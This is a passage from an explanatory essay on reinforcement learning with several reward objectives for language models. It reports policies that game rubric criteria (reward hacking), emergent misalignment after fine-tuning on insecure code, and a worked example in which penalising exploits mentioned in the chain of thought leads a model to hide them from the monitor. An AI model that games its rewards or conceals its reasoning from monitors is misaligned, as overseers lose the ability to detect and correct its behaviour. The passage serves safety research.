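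Using several scores can also help, because one may reject a bad response that another accepts. If two judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad responses, both accept only 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they make the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but that both made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. Adding judges may therefore help less than the calculation for independent errors suggests. Even with a 1% error rate, training can still reward bad responses, because 47% of groups of 64 bad responses would include at least one false pass.

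The reply is that each score still has to be right. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias, for example towards long or flattering answers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Averaging many judges removes independent noise but leaves any bias that they share. A non-linear rule can even make a bad score more influential. If training always improves the objective that is furthest behind, and one objective is behind only because its judge marks too harshly, that judge controls the update.

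New criteria also bring new loopholes. If each of 30 criteria independently has a 5% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one does is 79%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes policies that meet the wording of a criterion while violating its meaning, often with long answers of little substance. In a weighted sum, a policy that exploits a loophole in one of 30 criteria gains only a small share of the reward, whereas one that exploits a loophole in a single overall score could gain all of it.

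In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example with four attributes, the benefit of adding objectives depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If attributes can't fall below zero, optimising one gives a final total of 10, two give 14.1, three give 17.3 and all four give 20, so each added objective helps even while the list is incomplete. But if an omitted attribute can fall without limit and the other premises hold, optimising three of the four gives no protection. Using several objectives is therefore safer mainly when the worst possible outcome on the omitted attributes is tolerable.

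Whether a new reward closes a gap depends on what it measures. When Ichihara and colleagues penalised outputs in the wrong language, they closed a gap that the model had exploited during training. Ten more criteria for facts to mention would probably have made the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study longer. A check for false claims would cover something that the study's rubrics mostly left out, if the judge could reliably recognise such claims.

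*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly removes some criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing during training. If the criteria have equal weights and the same number remain each time, a response's score averaged over the random removals doesn't change, so any protection has to come from the added noise or from GRPO's normalisation. Rubric Dropout also can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

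### Effects on behaviour outside the training tasks

Training can also change behaviour that no objective measures and that doesn't compete with any objective. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of its answers were misaligned, and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These figures come from a small set of test questions, so they don't show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

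According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning in general nor the insecure code alone was enough to cause it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, with 30 answers to each of eight questions. Alignment, as scored by GPT-4o, fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

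Transfer through shared parameters explains this better than competition for resources does, because being hostile in conversation doesn't make code less secure. Caruana's networks learned to steer better because another task changed their internal representation. Similarly, a narrow task here seems to have changed a representation that the model also uses in conversation.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found direct evidence for this. They compared OpenAI models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified several features associated with misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so it doesn't come only from imitating bad examples.

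Further fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples restored alignment. The damage may therefore take little data to repair, but the developer first has to notice it, and a test set of coding problems wouldn't reveal it.

### Measurements kept out of training

Adding a useful measurement to the reward makes it less useful as a check. The physicians' criteria revealed the decline in medical answers partly because the policy had never trained on them. If the developer had added them to the reward, the answers might have improved, or the model might have learned to meet the criteria without giving better answers, and the developer would have needed another test to tell which had happened.

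The main current example is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 for passing its tests, which it does 50% of the time when it attempts the problem honestly and 90% of the time when it exploits a flaw in the tests. A monitor reads the reasoning and detects the exploit whenever the model mentions it, and the developer subtracts 1 from the reward each time. Honest work then earns 0.5 on average, an exploit mentioned in the reasoning earns −0.1, and an unmentioned exploit still earns 0.9. Training therefore favours the unmentioned exploit if the model ever produces it.

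Without the penalty, open and hidden exploits both earn 0.9, so training gives the model no reason to hide an exploit. The developer can then read about the flaw and repair the tests. But training rewards the exploit until the developer does so, and the insecure-code results suggest that rewarding bad behaviour may affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

In September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Another is to clean the training data and adjust graders to penalise exploits, so that training does not reward them.

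OpenAI accidentally broke this separation in some earlier runs, where graders saw the reasoning. Its analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found little cause for concern in those incidents, and Redwood Research's review mostly agreed. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring, and continues to aim to keep it out of the reward.

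In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind drew a finer distinction between rewards that are aligned with keeping the reasoning informative, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. In their account, the conflicting rewards pose the main danger.

Hiding the reasoning from graders protects it only partly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding certain answers can change how the model reasons. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether the reasoning still reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such tests both during training and before deployment.
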